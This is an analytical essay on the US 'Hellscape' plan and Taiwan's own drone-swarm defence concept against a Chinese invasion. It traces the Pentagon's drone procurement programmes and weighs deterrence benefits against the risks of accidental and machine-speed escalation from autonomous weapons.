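# Cheap drone swarms and the risk of escalation in a Taiwan conflict

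## The plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones

Hellscape is US Indo-Pacific Command's plan to meet a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The Chinese government claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as part of China and has never renounced taking it by force. To invade, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would have to ship tens of thousands of troops about 170 km across the Taiwan Strait and land them under fire. The drones would attack the fleet during the crossing. Since 2023 the Pentagon has started, renamed and reorganised several programmes to buy such drones, and two American analysts have drawn up a version of the plan for Taiwan's own forces.

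The idea became widely known in June 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had taken over the command the month before, described it to Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin. Paparo expected China to try to finish a short war before other countries could respond. As The Washington Times (2024) relayed the interview, he would send in the drones as soon as an invasion fleet began to move and make the attackers' lives "utterly miserable for a month", giving the main American and allied forces time to join the fight. The capabilities were classified and Paparo gave no details. Many accounts credit him with coining "hellscape" in that interview, but the command had used the word as early as August 2023.

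In this account the drones are a delaying force, and Paparo was blunt about their limits a few months later. In Brookings' *A Conversation with Commander of US Indo-Pacific Command Admiral Samuel Paparo* (2024), he called uncrewed systems ideal for enclosed spaces such as the strait, but described the Pacific as a contested area of roughly 8,000 by 8,000 miles, where a "pocket drone" with an hour's endurance would be useless. American troops on Okinawa would still need food, fuel and ammunition, and ships and aircraft would have to fight to deliver them. Longer range also makes drones more expensive. Paparo thought expendable drones should cost hundreds or thousands of dollars apiece, and drones that cheap cannot fly from Okinawa to the strait.

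### What the terms mean

Military planners call a drone *attritable* when it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it in use. A *swarm* is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, so a large number of drones each flown by its own pilot is not a swarm. Swarming would probably require further advances in artificial intelligence or networking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

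Drones vary in how much they do without a human. At the least autonomous level, a person steers the drone by radio all the way to the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may navigate and home in on its own, but it engages only targets that a human has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Autonomy matters in the strait because both sides would jam radio signals there, and a drone that depends on its pilot fails when it loses the radio link. Paparo told the Brookings audience that commanders "can never abdicate these decisions to a machine". That principle is hard to reconcile with a weapon that has to keep working after it loses contact.

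Following the dispute over the plan requires a few more terms. *Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, so neither feels pressure to do so. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is *deliberate* when a government knows the other side will see its act as escalatory, as when it sinks a troopship. It is *inadvertent* when a government acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory, as when it moves drone launchers forward as a precaution and the other side mistakes this for the start of an attack. It is *accidental* when it results from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunctioning drone ramming a coast guard cutter.

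Asked about a collision at sea that grows into a war, Admiral Paparo called the scenario "the stuff of fiction". He said American crews train to choose the safe course and commanders would pull back and let calmer judgment prevail, but both reasons depend on having people aboard.

### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

Hellscape addresses only one kind of attack, an invasion, in which ships carry troops toward the beaches and a defender can treat nearly everything in the approaching fleet as a target. In a blockade, the Chinese navy closes the waters around Taiwan and turns ships away by force or the threat of it. A quarantine looks more like policing. Coast guard cutters and the maritime militia, a fleet of nominally civilian boats under state direction, stop and inspect merchant ships while warships wait farther out.

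*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, judges a blockade to be China's most likely strategy. In its scenario, Beijing wears down the island's economy while trying to stay below the threshold of armed conflict. The study argues that Washington would probably not use fully autonomous weapons in those conditions, except to gather intelligence or lay advanced mines, because the risk of escalation is high and nobody can see clearly how the AI models make decisions. Paparo spoke of planning for everything between peacetime competition and a full invasion, and was confident that US forces could break a sea blockade. But a drone that attacks any ship it meets is of little use in waters full of tankers and coast guard cutters, so the plan does little to counter the more likely forms of pressure.

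### From Replicator to a drone command

The Pentagon began buying the drones through Replicator, a programme announced on 28 August 2023 by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence. It aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within two years, to offset what Hicks called China's advantage in mass. The Congressional Research Service sets out two reasons for this approach. Spreading firepower over many cheap machines leaves an enemy without a few obvious targets, and an enemy who shoots down a cheap drone with an expensive interceptor missile loses money on the exchange. The Pentagon moved $300 million from other accounts to start the work, secured another $200 million for 2024 and asked for $500 million for 2025.

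Officials kept most of their choices secret, but they confirmed the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles until it finds a target and dives into it; the Altius-600 and Ghost-X aircraft from the defence company Anduril; and the C-100, a small aircraft from Performance Drone Works. They also chose some uncrewed boats and hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and for command and control. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether the chosen systems had enough range for the Pacific or could cope with its weather.

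By the deadline of August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator until that summer, said that "thousands more on contract" were still coming off the assembly line, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and that others were unfinished when the Pentagon picked them. Officials also struggled to obtain software that could direct large numbers of different drones at once, which a swarm requires.

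Late in 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) inside Special Operations Command, it told The Washington Times (2025). Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that DAWG was a "pathfinder" that was working with drone makers to test drones and the tools for coordinating them (Breaking Defense, 2026). The group started with $225.9 million. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That request reflects the administration's ambition more than the number of drones in stock.

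Two more reorganisations followed within months. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put DAWG under a single manager for nearly all uncrewed systems. He conceded in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to link procurement with operations so that units in the field can change their drones quickly (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

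The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not give it, the planners noted, Hegseth can delegate powers the department already has.

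### A version for Taiwan

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that Taiwan should be planning the hellscape instead of the United States. Taiwanese forces are already on the island, whereas American forces would have to launch from far away unless they were stationed there. They would therefore need longer-range drones, which cost more and so come in smaller numbers. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose that Taiwan acquire tens of thousands of drones and arrange them in four layers, adapting a scheme of missiles and mines that the RAND Corporation published in 2009.

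| Layer | Distance from the coast | What the defenders do there |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | 80 to 40 km | Send underwater drones, drone boats, long-range attack drones and cruise missiles to scatter the fleet and use up its interceptors |
| Middle layer | 40 to 5 km | Slow and channel landing craft with sea mines, then hit them with one-way attack drones |
| Final run | 5 km to the shore | Attack vessels within visual range with short-range drones |
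| Beach | The landing beaches | Attack the troops and craft that get through |

Taiwan's forces would hide and disperse during the opening bombardment rather than contest it, then wait for the fleet to set out. High-altitude drones or balloons over the island, and small underwater drones keeping watch, would then report roughly where the ships were and which way they were heading. The outer layer needs only this approximate information. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that jamming will make it impossible to track individual ships from a distance, so the weapons would search for targets on their own and strike any ship they encountered.

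An underwater drone might count passing hulls and let the first few go, to improve its odds of hitting something valuable. Drone boats would follow preplanned routes into a designated "kill box" and look for targets there with cameras and radar. Each would carry at least 180 kg of explosives and ideally have a range of about 750 km, enough to set out from the island's east coast and approach the fleet from an unexpected side. The aerial drones would carry 50 to 100 kg warheads, which would rarely sink a ship but could wreck the radars and antennas it needs to do its job. Mobile air defences would stay hidden and fire just often enough to keep Chinese aircraft from patrolling over the launch sites. Though crude, weapons like these clearly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because they select which ship to attack within an area chosen by a person.

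Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones would hit two or three of these and the missiles the rest, partly because the drones would have drawn the defenders' fire. Even in this design, then, cheap drones supplement expensive missiles, which Taiwan has in limited numbers. China's navy has more than 140 major surface warships, so a single raid would do little to reduce it. Its troop transport is more vulnerable. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the navy's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in one trip, so each ship would have to cross repeatedly. Damaging a ship on its first crossing would therefore also disrupt its later trips. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculated the raid estimates themselves, and they call for further testing of the concept.

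Taiwan has bought drones on a smaller scale. In its 2023 defence report, the defence ministry planned for 7,700 military drones by 2028, and in 2024 it planned to buy about 1,000 with AI features, according to the Taipei Times. Even 7,700 is well short of the tens of thousands needed for the plan to fill the strait, in which most of the drones launched are expected to be lost. Drones have also had to compete with larger projects, including eight submarines for $16 billion and 66 F-16 fighters for $8.1 billion. Pettyjohn and Campbell want President Lai Ching-te's government to amend its special defence budget to favour domestically built drones. They concede that these will be expensive to make, because Taiwanese firms have to avoid Chinese parts, and that Taiwan lacks the doctrine and training to use a large arsenal well.

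### How much of it existed in late 2026

American drone production has picked up, but mostly in models that do not suit the strait. Under the Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon holds competitions, called Gauntlets, and buys small drones from the winners. By June 2026 it had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the armed services (Edwards 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). Component shortages then slowed deliveries from the first competition's winners (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). In September the Pentagon announced the winners of the second round and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). If those arrive, the United States will have a large number of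 drones, but Paparo's objection about distance applies to small ones. They would be useful in the last few kilometres off Taiwan, and only if they were already on the island.

The larger weapons have gone to the Middle East. The Pentagon announced in November that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems during the year to Central Command, which runs American operations there. Over 24,000 were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included about 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. By Pettyjohn and Campbell's arithmetic, 1,300 attack drones would be enough for thirteen raids. Without cruise missiles to follow them, the drones might damage 26 to 39 ships if every raid went as well as the first and the strait were within their range.

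How soon autonomous drones will be ready depends on what they have to do. The Belfer analysts, whose chronology of Replicator ends in December 2024, estimated that the fully autonomous weapons they think Taiwan's defence requires were at least five years away. Those weapons would have to apply the laws of war and the rules of engagement without consulting a human. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which may have shortened the wait for suitable models, but the analysts also worried about batteries, onboard computing power and the scarcity of real data on how Chinese forces behave. Pettyjohn and Campbell avoid most of these problems by requiring much less autonomy. A torpedo-carrying drone that counts hulls needs little intelligence if its operators are willing to let it hit any ship in the area.

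However many drones the United States builds, it is uncertain whether they would take part at all. Washington has long declined to say whether it would defend Taiwan. President Joe Biden said repeatedly that it would, but President Donald Trump has been more equivocal and has complained that Taiwan should pay for its protection. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that the 2026 National Defense Strategy promises a strong defence of the island chain that includes Taiwan but does not mention Taiwan itself. They designed their version of the plan to work if no American help came.

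Paparo's version has the harder timetable because the drones must be nearby before the fleet sails. At Brookings, he refused to discuss storing Replicator systems in the Philippines, Japan or South Korea. The four newest Philippine sites open to American forces, three of which face Taiwan, held only relief supplies at the time. The Belfer study assumes that intelligence would give Washington enough warning to act, but accepts that with less notice the United States might deploy few such weapons. A president who had not yet decided whether to fight would then have to decide, during a crisis, whether to start moving the drones in under Chinese surveillance.

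## The case that cheap drones deter an invasion

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender instead threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, for example by bombing its ports or cutting off its trade. Supporters of Hellscape are arguing for denial, so they only have to show that Chinese leaders would doubt they could take Taiwan with losses they were willing to accept, not that drones would defeat China.

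In September 2023, Kathleen Hicks said she wanted China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day", according to the Belfer Center study. China has more ships, missiles and troops near Taiwan than the United States does, and Breaking Defense reported that Hicks proposed to counter that mass "with mass of our own". In remarks published by the U.S. Department of Defense, she said cheap autonomous systems could help a determined defender keep a larger aggressor from achieving its objectives.

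### Denying a quick victory

Paparo's version of the argument depends on gaining time. According to Rogin's column, which iSideWith reposted, China's leader Xi Jinping wants to avoid Vladimir Putin's mistake of 2022, when a failed opening assault on Ukraine became a long war of attrition. If Xi would attack only if he expected a short war, a month of delay might be enough to deter him.

American commanders also need time, because war games suggest that the United States could lose dozens of ships in a fight over Taiwan and run out of long-range munitions within the first week, according to a Belfer Center study. The main American air-launched anti-ship missile costs $3 million and takes two years to build. Drawing on more than a decade of such games, Air Force general Clinton Hinote said American forces were losing them, and "losing the wargames faster". In RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the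 Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), he described inexpensive drones as one of the new elements that could complicate an invasion.

Pettyjohn and Campbell base their case on the difficulty of landing an army under fire. The Allies put 156,115 troops ashore on the first day in Normandy, while the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land about an eighth as many in one trip. China could requisition civilian ferries to carry more, but those need a secure beach or an artificial harbour, which the first troops ashore would have to capture or protect. Landing craft would approach in waves of about 20 because the beaches are small. If drones and mines disrupt the sequence, units arrive in the wrong places without their commanders or heavy weapons. Keeping enough ships out of action for several days would therefore slow the landing and might stall it, even if Taiwan did not sink the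 fleet.

### Fewer targets for a surprise strike

A surprise attack is most effective when the enemy keeps much of its strength in a few places. American power in the western Pacific is concentrated on aircraft carriers and at a small number of air bases. China has about 1,000 short-range ballistic missiles that can reach Taiwan in eight minutes, according to the Belfer Center, and about as many medium-range missiles for targets farther away. A few dozen well-aimed missiles could ground an air wing.

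Thousands of small launchers are much harder for China's missiles to hit. A missile launcher that fits on a tripod can go into a building, and Pettyjohn and Campbell note that a pickup truck with drones in the back looks like any other vehicle. China would have to find each launcher and then use a missile that costs more than the target. If the drones can survive the opening bombardment, China gains less by striking first, so supporters can claim on this point that drones improve crisis stability. Hicks emphasized dispersal throughout her tenure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Final Speech, Hicks Touts Work to Thwart China's A2/AD Strategy* describes her presenting it as a way to challenge China while cautioning against miscalculation.

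The advantage depends on where the drones are. Taiwanese crews could scatter theirs across cities and forests, but if the United States stored several thousand in two or three warehouses on Okinawa or Luzon, those warehouses would also be worth a surprise strike.

Patt and Clark, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, propose a specialised "hedge force" of uncrewed systems for cases such as a Taiwan invasion. They estimate that buying and running it would cost about as much as two of the US Navy's planned destroyers or one of its planned attack submarines. They think it would deter mainly by making Chinese planners less certain of the outcome.

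### Counting launch cells

Supporters of the plan expect cheap drones to make Chinese warships use up the missiles they store in vertical tubes called launch cells. The Belfer Center study counts 25 Luyang III destroyers with 64 cells each and eight Renhai cruisers with 112 each, for a total of 2,496 cells on China's most capable escorts. Taiwan's government has proposed buying more than 200,000 aerial drones and more than 1,000 drone boats as part of a $40 billion special defence budget, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

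| Taiwan's planned drones | Number | Drones per launch cell |
|---|---|---|
| Military drones planned in 2023 for delivery by 2028 | 7,700 | 3.1 |
| Aerial drones in the proposed special budget | 200,000 | 80 |
| Drone boats in the proposed special budget | 1,000 | 0.4 |

Drones also appear to give the defender a cost advantage. Chinese analysts estimate that stopping a drone with a conventional missile system costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. If an invading fleet used one $200,000 interceptor per drone, it would spend $20 million to shoot down 100 drones, so the defender would come out ahead if each drone cost less than $200,000. The supply of interceptors probably matters more than their price, because a ship that has fired its missiles cannot easily reload during a battle.

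But this calculation is very rough. The cells also hold cruise missiles, anti-ship missiles and anti-submarine weapons, so if each cell holds one missile, there are fewer than 2,496 interceptors. But the 33 ships are among 153 major surface warships counted in the same study, and many of the others also carry air-defence missiles. The count dates from January 2025, and China has kept building ships since. Fighter aircraft would also shoot down some drones before they reached the ships, and guns and jammers could stop others without using any missile cells.

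The drones' range affects the result most. The escorts would be in the outer layer of the defence, where Pettyjohn and Campbell want attack drones that can fly at least 300 km. The first-person-view drones they propose for the beaches fly about 5 km. The Diplomat (2025) reported that Taiwan still lacked enough larger strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle while they search for a target. If one in a hundred of the 200,000 drones could reach the escorts, Taiwan would have 2,000 usable against them, or fewer than one per cell.

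The supply of expensive missiles also limits how many raids Taiwan could mount. Pettyjohn and Campbell's raid of 100 drones and 50 Harpoon missiles would empty 150 cells if the fleet fired one interceptor at each weapon. Seventeen such raids would empty all 2,496 cells but would take 850 Harpoons. In 2020 Washington approved the sale of 400 for Taiwan's coastal launchers, enough for eight raids and about half the cells. Taiwan also makes its own anti-ship missiles, which would add to that supply. Each raid would be expensive, because 50 Harpoons at about $1.4 million each cost $70 million.

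Recent wars support mixing drones with missiles more than relying on drones alone. The Strategist's *How Taiwan must prepare to face Chinese drone saturation* says that when Pakistan sent drones against India, anti-aircraft guns cheaply shot down most of them, but enough got through that India fired many expensive interceptors. Iran's drones reportedly helped its ballistic missiles get past Israeli defences. Long-range cruise missile strikes on ports accounted for about half the major Russian vessels that Ukraine destroyed in the Black Sea, and two anti-ship missiles sank the cruiser Moskva. The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (June 2025) uses that record to warn against copying land warfare at sea, where distances are longer and warheads have to be larger.

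### Jamming and lasers

Chinese forces are not yet good at stopping swarms. *Rethinking Denial* (Rinaldi and Vartanian, 2025), a US Army War College study, reports that anti-aircraft artillery was only 40 per cent effective against drones in one PLA exercise in 2024. Jamming works better, at least against drones that need a pilot or satellite navigation. The Belfer Center analysts report that jamming made drones in Ukraine markedly less effective from late summer 2024. Jamming therefore pushes Taiwan and the United States towards more autonomous drones, which cost more. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that the cameras used for homing in Ukraine would work at sea and want each drone to carry a small radar.

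Lasers threaten the cost argument more directly. Chinese analysts put the price of a laser shot at about one dollar, and lasers do not use up interceptor missiles. In a 2022 test in Xi'an, three vehicle-mounted lasers working with a radar defeated six small rotor drones at distances of 1.8 to 3 km. Six drones are far fewer than a raid of 100, though, and a laser needs plenty of electricity and a clear line to its target, which smoke can block. Rinaldi and Vartanian nevertheless expect lasers of 50 and 100 kilowatts to cause difficulties for Hellscape if China fields them within five to ten years. On their timetable, the plan to exhaust the fleet's interceptors is most convincing before the early 2030s. After that, Hellscape would depend more on mines and underwater drones, which lasers cannot reach.

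### An arms race with a larger manufacturer

China can also answer drones with more drones. The Belfer Center analysts expect Replicator to feed a security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and alarms the other into doing the same. They think the race could favour Beijing because it has more factories, lower costs and a strong commercial drone industry. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis, concluded that China was already better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion. It cites Ukraine as a warning because Ukrainians kept inventing new ways to fight with drones, but Russia then copied them and built more drones.

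Taiwan can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. At that rate, it would need at least 20 years to make the roughly 200,000 that Ukraine makes each month. Taiwan's government aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Ukraine's output shows that fast growth is possible, but Ukrainian firms can buy Chinese parts, which Taiwanese firms are trying to avoid.

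McKinney argues in *Closing the Deterrence Gap* that the military balance in the strait is more unequal than at any time in the past 70 years, and that this inequality makes an attack possible. On this view, refusing to arm would not reduce tensions. The argument has force because China was building up its forces long before Replicator. Taiwan also does not have to match China drone for drone, since its drones have to stop ships, which China cannot replace quickly. But a large enough gap in drone production could still matter, because China's drones would hunt Taiwan's launch crews, and the more drones China has, the fewer Taiwan will be able to launch.

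### Keeping the fighting away from the mainland

If drones can stop an invasion at sea, the United States might have less need to bomb missile bases and ports in nuclear-armed China. This would be a considerable advantage, but Paparo, Hicks, and Pettyjohn and Campbell do not base their case on it. *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) makes the nearest argument, though it concerns American strategy as a whole. It concludes that denial offers the best balance between winning and controlling escalation. The alternative is to inflict military losses until Beijing gives up, but the paper doubts planners could find targets whose loss would achieve this without provoking a much larger war.

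In *Hellscape Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) criticise Taiwanese officers who remain attached to the idea of punishing counterattacks on the mainland. They object that this thinking keeps money in sophisticated weapons that would not survive, not that the attacks would escalate the conflict.

Drones in the strait would not remove the temptation to strike the mainland. China would bombard Taiwan and threaten American bases with missiles launched from there, and sinking landing craft would not stop those missiles. A commander losing airfields to them would still want to hit the launchers.

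### Attacking before the drones are ready

A defence that is still being built gives an attacker a reason to act before it is ready. The Diplomat describes a "capability window paradox" in which China sees its chance of an easy victory shrinking as Taiwan's drones approach full effectiveness. Greggo (2024) raises the same problem with the American plan in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, asking why China's leaders would wait until the United States was ready to stop them if they may be able to take Taiwan by 2027.

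Taiwan's drone build-up might push China to attack before the drones arrive, but attacking early helps only an attacker who is ready, and China is still short of landing craft. The Diplomat expected Taiwan's drones to peak in about 2025 or 2026, and China has not attacked. This is weak evidence, because the drones are late, so the window for an early attack has moved too. This argument about timing also applies to any improvement in Taiwan's defences, including mines and missiles, and if it were decisive, Taiwan could never safely arm. It does support buying quickly and saying little until the weapons arrive. But a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to publish a version of its drone plans.

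Both sides of this dispute assume that Beijing watches the military balance closely and acts on it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, tested something close to that assumption in November 2025 in a two-day war game about long-range undersea drones. Drew Holliday, a former US defence intelligence officer who led the team playing China, concluded that such drones might affect how the PLA fought but would not deter it. In *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026), he argues that Chinese leaders would go to war because they had decided peaceful unification was no longer possible, and the PLA would then plan around the drones. If so, a few thousand drones would neither prevent the war nor hasten it. The game covered only one type of drone, with assumed capabilities, but its sponsor, a company that develops undersea drones, is unlikely to have wanted this result.

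### Moving drones in a crisis

Drones survive missile strikes by leaving their depots beforehand. The Diplomat points out that crews spreading out along the coast to defend the beaches could look to Beijing as if they were preparing to attack. Chinese commanders would then have less time to judge what they were seeing and more reason to strike first. This undercuts the claim about crisis stability, because drones have to disperse before they become hard to target.

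A drone with a 5 km range threatens only forces near Taiwan's beaches. But a 300 km attack drone launched from the west coast could cross the strait and hit a Chinese port, and the outer layer of the defense needs thousands of these. Taiwan could keep its drone crews dispersed all the time, so that it wouldn't have to move them suddenly in a crisis. This seems the most promising remedy, though it would cost more in guards, maintenance and training. It would be harder to do the same with mines. Pettyjohn and Campbell want an early decision to mine the approaches to the beaches, and minelayers putting to sea would be hard to hide.

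The problem is worse for American drones because they have to come from somewhere else. CNAS recommended that Washington consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in advance, since delivering them under fire would be dangerous, but warned that the military benefit had to be weighed against the geostrategic risk. Undersea drones can move in unseen, as they did in the Aquatic Tiger game, but they were of little use there as a signal of resolve because they were hidden.

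### Strategic ambiguity

Washington has tried to deter both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence by not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. Greggo objects that publicising the Hellscape plan reveals to Beijing that the United States is contemplating a military response, and calls the plan a shaky attempt at deterrence. The objection seems overstated, since having a plan does not commit the United States to using it, and Chinese officers have long assumed that American forces might intervene. The plan's timetable is harder to reconcile with ambiguity, because a president could not leave the decision open once the fleet moved.

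Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, wants the United States to replace ambiguity with a clear commitment to Taiwan. He argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute that China's decision to invade may no longer depend on whether Taiwan moves towards independence, in which case ambiguity no longer serves its double purpose. Patt and Clark think uncrewed forces would make such a commitment more credible, because the United States would expect to lose fewer people in keeping it.

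Pettyjohn and Campbell avoid the question by assigning the plan to Taiwan. Hutto doubts that Taiwan will adopt it. Its armed forces buy fighters and submarines partly because sovereign states have them, and the party that controls the legislature disagrees with the president's party about how serious the Chinese threat is. Hutto also cites surveys finding that Taiwanese who trusted their military were more willing to fight. Replacing familiar weapons with drones could weaken that trust, though nobody has shown that it would, and Ukraine's experience might strengthen it.

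### Blockades and tripwires

The drones help Taiwan least in a blockade, and Pettyjohn and Campbell acknowledge that their concept does not apply to the lesser threats Taiwan faces more often. The Belfer Center analysts consider autonomy a poor fit because, when each side is trying to make the other back down without a war, leaders want to decide for themselves whether an opponent has crossed a line. They add that programmers would struggle to write rules for a drone that were neither too aggressive nor too passive, and that crewed ships or remotely piloted aircraft could do the escorting and surveillance just as well.

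In theory, an autonomous weapon could serve as a tripwire. Washington would announce that drones will attack any Chinese vessel entering Taiwan's territorial waters, and Beijing would know that no president could call them off. But Beijing cannot inspect the software to confirm that American commanders have handed over the decision. If it suspects a bluff, the Belfer analysts expect it to test the threat gradually, perhaps with one coast guard cutter and then several. The United States would then have to choose between allowing the cutters through and having its drones start a war over a customs inspection.

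Other kinds of drone may be more useful. The Belfer analysts think semi-autonomous drones under human orders could, for example, escort support aircraft behind the front lines. In Aquatic Tiger, Garlauskas and colleagues rated the impact of long-range undersea drones as medium against a blockade, partly because they could help clear mines from Taiwan's ports, and low against an invasion. In the simulated conflict, China destroyed these drones in the strait faster than the American team could replace them, and had little fear of escalation because nobody was aboard.

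Supporters can fairly reply that invasion is the only option that assures China of control over the island. If drones made an invasion unworkable, a blockade would be somewhat less threatening, because Taiwan could hold out without fearing a landing afterward. But a blockade would also make an invasion harder to detect in advance. Chinese warships would already be at sea around Taiwan, and the Belfer analysts expect that Washington would have less time to notice a shift from blockade to invasion. The defenders would have to decide whether the ships leaving port were reinforcing the blockade or carrying the first wave of troops, and whether to release weapons that attack any ship they find.

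## The case that swarms make a crisis harder to control

Critics of Hellscape fear a fight that neither government chose. A single drone could start one if it hit a ship by mistake and the other side had to guess whether anyone had ordered the attack. Automated systems on both sides could also start one by responding to each other before any leader knows something is wrong.

### One drone, the wrong ship

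Suppose Taiwan sends armed drone boats to sea during a blockade, and Chinese jamming cuts the link to one of them. Its designers expected jamming, so the boat keeps searching for targets. Its software misidentifies a Chinese coast guard cutter as a landing ship, and the boat rams it, killing a dozen sailors. Taipei announces that the boat malfunctioned. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so Chinese leaders must judge the claim mostly by what they already believe about Taiwan's intentions.

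After a collision, the captain of a crewed ship can stop, apologise by radio and pick up survivors, while a drone leaves only wreckage. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of how American and Chinese uncrewed systems might meet at sea and in the air, notes that outsiders cannot readily check, among other things, whether a person was steering a drone or how its programmers set it to respond when something came too close. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that inspecting the software would not help much, because its owner could change it within minutes.

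The critics have limited support from history. CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have begun by accident, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, know of no accidental war. The closest case in the CNAS study is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, when American forces in bad weather mistook false radar returns for a North Vietnamese torpedo boat attack and Washington went to war over it. But according to the study, even then the US defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to advance his own agenda. An accident is probably most dangerous when one government is already looking for a reason to fight.

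Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous weapon might hit a command post that also serves nuclear forces, or that a third country might hack a drone to set two rivals against each other. The attack drones planned for the outer layer could reach command posts near the Chinese coast.

The chance of at least one wrongful attack rises with the number of drones released. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack, the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. The error rate is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

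| Assumed chance of error per drone | At least one wrongful attack, 1,000 drones | At least one wrongful attack, 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

Drones of the same model run the same software, so their errors would not be independent. A flaw that makes one drone mistake a car ferry for a troopship will probably mislead the others too. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 drones err together or not at all, the chance of any wrongful attack falls to 0.1 per cent, but a failure would involve the whole force. The average is one wrongful attack per release either way. The rare mass failure is surely worse for a crisis, since Beijing could excuse one stray drone more easily than several hundred.

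### Machine speed

*Machine speed* means that automated systems act faster than people can review or stop their actions. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a severe crisis. A sensor in one swarm misidentifies sunlight glinting off metal as a rocket flame. The software has a fraction of a second to respond, and the swarm may be destroyed if it waits, so it fires. The other swarm's software detects this real attack and fires back. Both programs have worked as designed, and officers on each side learn of the exchange only once it is well under way.

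Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test for this beforehand, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since neither military would give the other its software. They point to similar runaway reactions between civilian algorithms. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped to drive down share prices in New York until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls the military equivalent "flash wars". No authority could impose circuit breakers on the Chinese and American armed forces as a stock exchange can on all its traders.

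In the past, people have kept false alarms from leading to escalation. American and Soviet warning systems mistakenly reported nuclear attacks several times, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds, and officers found the mistakes by double-checking. They had time to check because even the fastest missiles would have left them 10 to 30 minutes.

Leaders may have more time than that in the strait. Pettyjohn and Campbell's outer layer begins 80 km from Taiwan. A ship moving at 15 knots, or about 28 km an hour, takes nearly three hours to cover that distance and about six to cross the whole strait. Leaders who see an invasion fleet set out may therefore have hours to decide whether to release the drones. But once a drone reaches the ships, it picks one in seconds, and under heavy jamming nobody can call it back.

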